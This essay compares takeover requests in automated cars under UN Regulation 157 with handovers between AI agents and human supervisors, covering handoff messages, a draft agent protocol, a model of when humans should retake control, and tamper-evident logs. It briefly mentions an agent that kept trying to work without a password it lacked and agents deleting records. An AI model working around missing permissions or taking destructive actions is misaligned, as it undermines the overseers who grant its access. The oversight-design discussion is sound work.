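Under UN Regulation 157, a car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over or if the car suffers a severe failure. The failure can be in the automation, such as a broken control unit, or in the vehicle as a whole, such as a loss of brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. If a collision is imminent and gentle or moderate braking could no longer avoid it, the car instead performs an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver.

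During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car looks for somewhere to stop. The regulation's examples include the hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the side of the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. A car that can change lanes by itself can reach more of these places. The regulation originally limited automated driving to 60 kilometres an hour. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that an amendment that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130, but only in cars that can change lanes during this manoeuvre.

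Stopping takes a lot of road. The changes GlobalAutoRegs summarises include a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared for one kind of fallback. At that rate, a car doing 70 miles an hour needs:

stopping time = 31.3 ÷ 4 ≈ 7.8 seconds

stopping distance = 31.3² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 122 metres

If the car holds its speed for a ten-second transition period and then brakes, it travels about 435 metres between making the request and stopping. If it makes the request exactly ten seconds before it would reach the cones, it has to start braking after about six seconds to stop short of them when braking at this rate. The woman would still have four seconds left to take over. A manufacturer that wants to give her the full ten seconds must therefore make the car request help earlier or slow down during the transition period.

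A stopped car can itself be a hazard. It may be just beyond a bend or in a tunnel with no hard shoulder, and drivers behind it may be doing 70. The car's options depend on why it is stopping. If the driver has simply not responded, the sensors and brakes probably still work, so the car may be able to continue slowly to a safer place. If a control unit has failed, the car may have to stop where it is. "Minimal" risk means the risk of the least dangerous option available, which may still be quite dangerous.

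Switching off while the driver is unprepared is usually worse than stopping the vehicle. The proposal that GlobalAutoRegs lists under the four countries and the safety council would require the system to fall back to a safer state, rather than follow a procedure for switching off, if there is too little time for a transition. This rule is sensible because a driver with too little time is less able to help.

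### Handing work back from an AI agent

The developer who came back from her meeting found an agent that needed a password and a long record of its attempts to manage without one. A good handoff message would save her from reading most of that record. It would tell her:

- what the agent thinks its task is
- what it has changed, and which changes it can undo
- what it tried and why it stopped
- the one decision it needs from her, with the likely effect of each answer
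- what it will do if she does not reply

Software companies could also agree on a standard form for such messages. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft standard for workspaces that people and agents share. It includes a specific message for abstaining, so that a supervisor can distinguish an agent that has decided it should not make a choice from one that has crashed or run out of time.

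The protocol also lets an agent ask a narrow question with fixed options, a deadline and a default answer. The billing agent might ask whether a same-day cancellation counts as a refund, and leave those accounts alone if nobody replies within an hour. This keeps the work moving while the developer is in a meeting, but it can also mean that her silence counts as consent. Defaults should therefore only be actions that the agent can easily reverse, never something like deleting a table.

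CHAP has optional messages for transferring work between people or agents, for example at the end of a shift. Its vocabulary also includes accepting and declining a task. A company could use these to require that the sender remain responsible until the recipient accepts, much as one pilot confirms aloud that the other has the controls. That would prevent an agent from passing a half-finished database repair to someone who has gone home. Work would sometimes stop because nobody accepted it, so the company would need to name a person who must accept it.

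Control can also pass to an agent in stages. In CHAP's "shadow" mode, the workspace records the agent's output but does not deliver it. In "trial" mode, people review every result, and in "production" mode, the company decides which results to review. Shahid and colleagues suggest deciding when to promote an agent based on evidence such as how often people override it. They distinguish changes that improve the wording of a sound decision from changes that replace the decision, because the two indicate different faults. But a low override rate might also mean that reviewers have stopped reading, so it should not be enough for promotion on its own.

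CHAP's two working implementations show that software can exchange the protocol's messages, but not that people make better decisions with them. Shahid and colleagues accept that the protocol cannot stop someone from approving work without reading it.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that delivering records does not show that the recipient has understood them. The paper looks at the documentation of several customer-service products, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which gives a human representative the conversation history and relevant variables, and Intercom's Fin, which can add an AI-written summary. Neither product's documentation describes any check that the representative has understood.

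Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover", in which the receiving team has to explain the scope of the work, apply what it knows, find the right experts and identify unanswered questions before anyone relies on the transfer. The developer might have to explain what the script would do to the finance team's table before she could run it. If she could not explain it, she would at least know to ask.

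Such tests take time, and a correct answer to one question does not prove that someone understands the whole task. Records of who failed could also be used to monitor staff. Zhu and colleagues have so far applied the idea only to a hypothetical case. Testing seems worth trying when a team takes over a live system, but a quiz at every permission prompt would probably worsen approval fatigue.

### A mathematical model of taking back control

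An agent may never ask for help, so its supervisor also has to decide when to step in. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as a trade-off over time. Its model is based on the observation that errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the results of that edit may mislead it further.

At any moment, the model keeps track of the quality of the project, who is in control, and how recently errors have occurred. There are two possible arrangements. Either a person directs the work with the agent's help, or the agent works alone with only a small automatic safeguard. The model counts two types of error: false beliefs about the project and actions that the agent cannot or may not take. Either type can make both more likely. In simplified form:

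error rate = base rate + (1 − checking effort) × remaining effect of past errors

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base rate is 0.1 errors an hour and that each error adds 0.4 to the rate, with this addition halving every hour. If the agent made one error an hour ago and another just now, the rate is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. A person who checks with an effort of 0.5 reduces it to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If she doesn't check but three hours pass without another error, it falls to about 0.18. Even perfect checking would leave the base rate of 0.1.

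While in control, the person chooses what work to do and how carefully to check. Under either arrangement, the supervisor also chooses how urgently to switch to the other. The aim is to maximise:

final quality + progress along the way − operating and checking costs − instability − costs of switching

Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to find a good policy in a simulated project. The scores below have no everyday units, and closer to zero is better.

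| Policy | Score when the agent starts in control | Score when the person starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always in control | −98.1 | |
| Person always in control | | −96.0 |
| Switching, without a memory of when errors occurred | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Switching, with that memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best score with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching control in response to recent errors did better than leaving either the person or the automated system permanently in control. When the person started in control, a policy that switched without a memory of recent errors did worse than never handing over control. After a cluster of errors, the learned policy was more likely to give the person control. During quiet periods, it checked less and was more likely to return control to the automated system.

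The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started in control, the person was in charge 46 per cent of the time under the standard settings. This fell to 1 per cent when each error had half as much effect on later ones, and rose to 74 per cent when it had one and a half times as much. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 25 per cent below its standard value to 25 per cent above cut the person's share from 76 to 14 per cent. Higher switching fees tended to leave control with whoever had it first.

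Yan and colleagues found some evidence for the clustering in recorded coding sessions and a set of benchmark runs, where recent errors helped to predict later ones. But they describe this analysis as exploratory, and the evidence that switching helps comes entirely from the simulation.

The most doubtful assumption is that the supervisor sees each error promptly. Programmers in the silent-fault experiment fixed fewer than half of the hidden faults, so a real supervisor might think an agent was making few errors when it was doing damage unnoticed. The model also doesn't cover emergencies, because the supervisor sets the rate of switching and not its exact time. At two switches an hour, the average wait is half an hour, with a 37 per cent chance of a longer one. That is too slow if an agent is deleting customer records, so the supervisor also needs a stop button.

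Based on the model, it seems useful in less urgent cases to keep checking for a while after an error, even if the next piece of work looks fine. The programmers in that experiment instead seemed to become less alert after a single success.

### Recording who had control

After a crash or a deleted database, investigators need to reconstruct both who had control and what that person could have known. The records should answer at least these questions:

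| Question | In a car | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who had control? | The time of each switch and what caused it | Who held the task and when she accepted it |
| When did the person learn that she was needed? | The time of the request and of each stronger warning | When the request arrived and when she opened it |
| What could she have known? | What the car displayed and what its sensors detected | The exact text and files that the agent showed her |
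| What did she do? | Her gaze, hands, steering and pedal inputs | Her answer, her changes and her reasons |
| What did the machine do meanwhile? | Its speed, any steering help and the start of any minimal risk manoeuvre | Every command it ran, and which version of the agent ran it |

The system has to log the times of a handover precisely. In Tempe, the automation disengaged 0.02 seconds before the impact, so a log that recorded only whole seconds might not have shown who was in control at impact. The UN regulation requires a data storage system that can show how the automation and the driver interacted, so it must record more than whether the automation was on.

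Records must also go back far enough to include the request to take over. The May 2026 proposal would have cars keep images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a car crashes twelve seconds after making the request, and the crash is the trigger, the images would start five seconds after the request, so they would miss both the request and the driver's first reaction to it. Other data might fill the gap, but a court deciding whether the driver responded promptly would want to see those five seconds.

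For agents, CHAP keeps a log that participants can add to but not edit. Each entry can include a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Undoing an action adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. Because the log is permanent, Shahid and colleagues advise keeping sensitive material elsewhere and storing only a reference to it in the log.

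A tamper-proof record can still be unfair. If it contains the developer's approval but not the uninformative prompt she saw, it will make her look more responsible than she was. Companies should therefore record what the system showed the person as carefully as they record her answer. The person also needs access to the record so that she can defend herself.

### Better handovers or fewer of them

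Even successful handovers can disrupt other traffic. Alms and Wagner (2026), in *Investigating Traffic Effects of Control Transitions in Level 3 Conditional Driving*, simulated a German motorway with a stretch where automated cars had to return control to their drivers. Before each handover, the car slowed down to open a gap in front of it. The cars behind had to slow down too, and the slowdown grew as it spread back through the traffic.

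With up to 10 per cent automated cars, the road carried nearly as much traffic as it did without handovers. At 20 per cent it carried clearly less, and the loss grew as the share rose. Potentially dangerous interactions were most common when about 20 to 40 per cent of cars were automated. Making the takeover requests at different points along the road reduced the losses but did not remove them. Fewer than 3 per cent of drivers in the simulation took longer than ten seconds to take over, so missed takeovers were not the main cause of the losses. The size of the effect depends on how much the cars slow down before a handover. A different design might reduce this slowing, though probably by giving drivers less room for mistakes.

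These results strengthen the case for vehicles that never need a user to take over. Passengers in such a vehicle can sleep, need not be able to drive, and cannot become criminally responsible because a ten-second transition period has ended. The company that operates the vehicle has to plan for the roadworks and cannot rely on a passenger who has been watching a film. Better warnings make users more likely to respond in time, but a vehicle that never needs a user to take over also protects people who would not have responded to any warning.

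The industry and its regulators have been moving partly in this direction. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some carmakers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and narrow operating conditions, and that some of these carmakers plan to go straight to Level 4. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the new UN regulation as No. 185.

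Vehicles without a user have drawbacks too. They must handle everything they meet on their permitted routes or stop safely, so they may serve fewer places and cost more. If a vehicle gets stuck, a remote worker may have to help, and that worker also has to work out what has happened, without seeing the scene directly. Removing the user is no improvement if the company replaces her with a remote worker who must react within seconds.

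For private cars that can drive themselves for only part of a journey, a good compromise would be to hand over control only when parked. The car could leave the motorway, stop at a service area and let the driver take the wheel when ready. The stop would add a few minutes, and the car would have to be able to drive to the service area. But the driver would have no deadline, and a driver who did not feel fit to drive could refuse without stranding the car in a live lane. Handovers at speed would then be needed only when something unexpected went wrong, and the car should be able to stop safely in those cases anyway.

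A similar choice arises with AI agents. If the billing agent works on a copy of the database and has no permission to delete the original, the developer does not need to spot the dangerous command in a long series of prompts. The agent would still need to ask her about the refund rules. Yan and colleagues likewise treat restricted permissions and separate working environments as the first safeguard, with human supervision for the decisions that remain.
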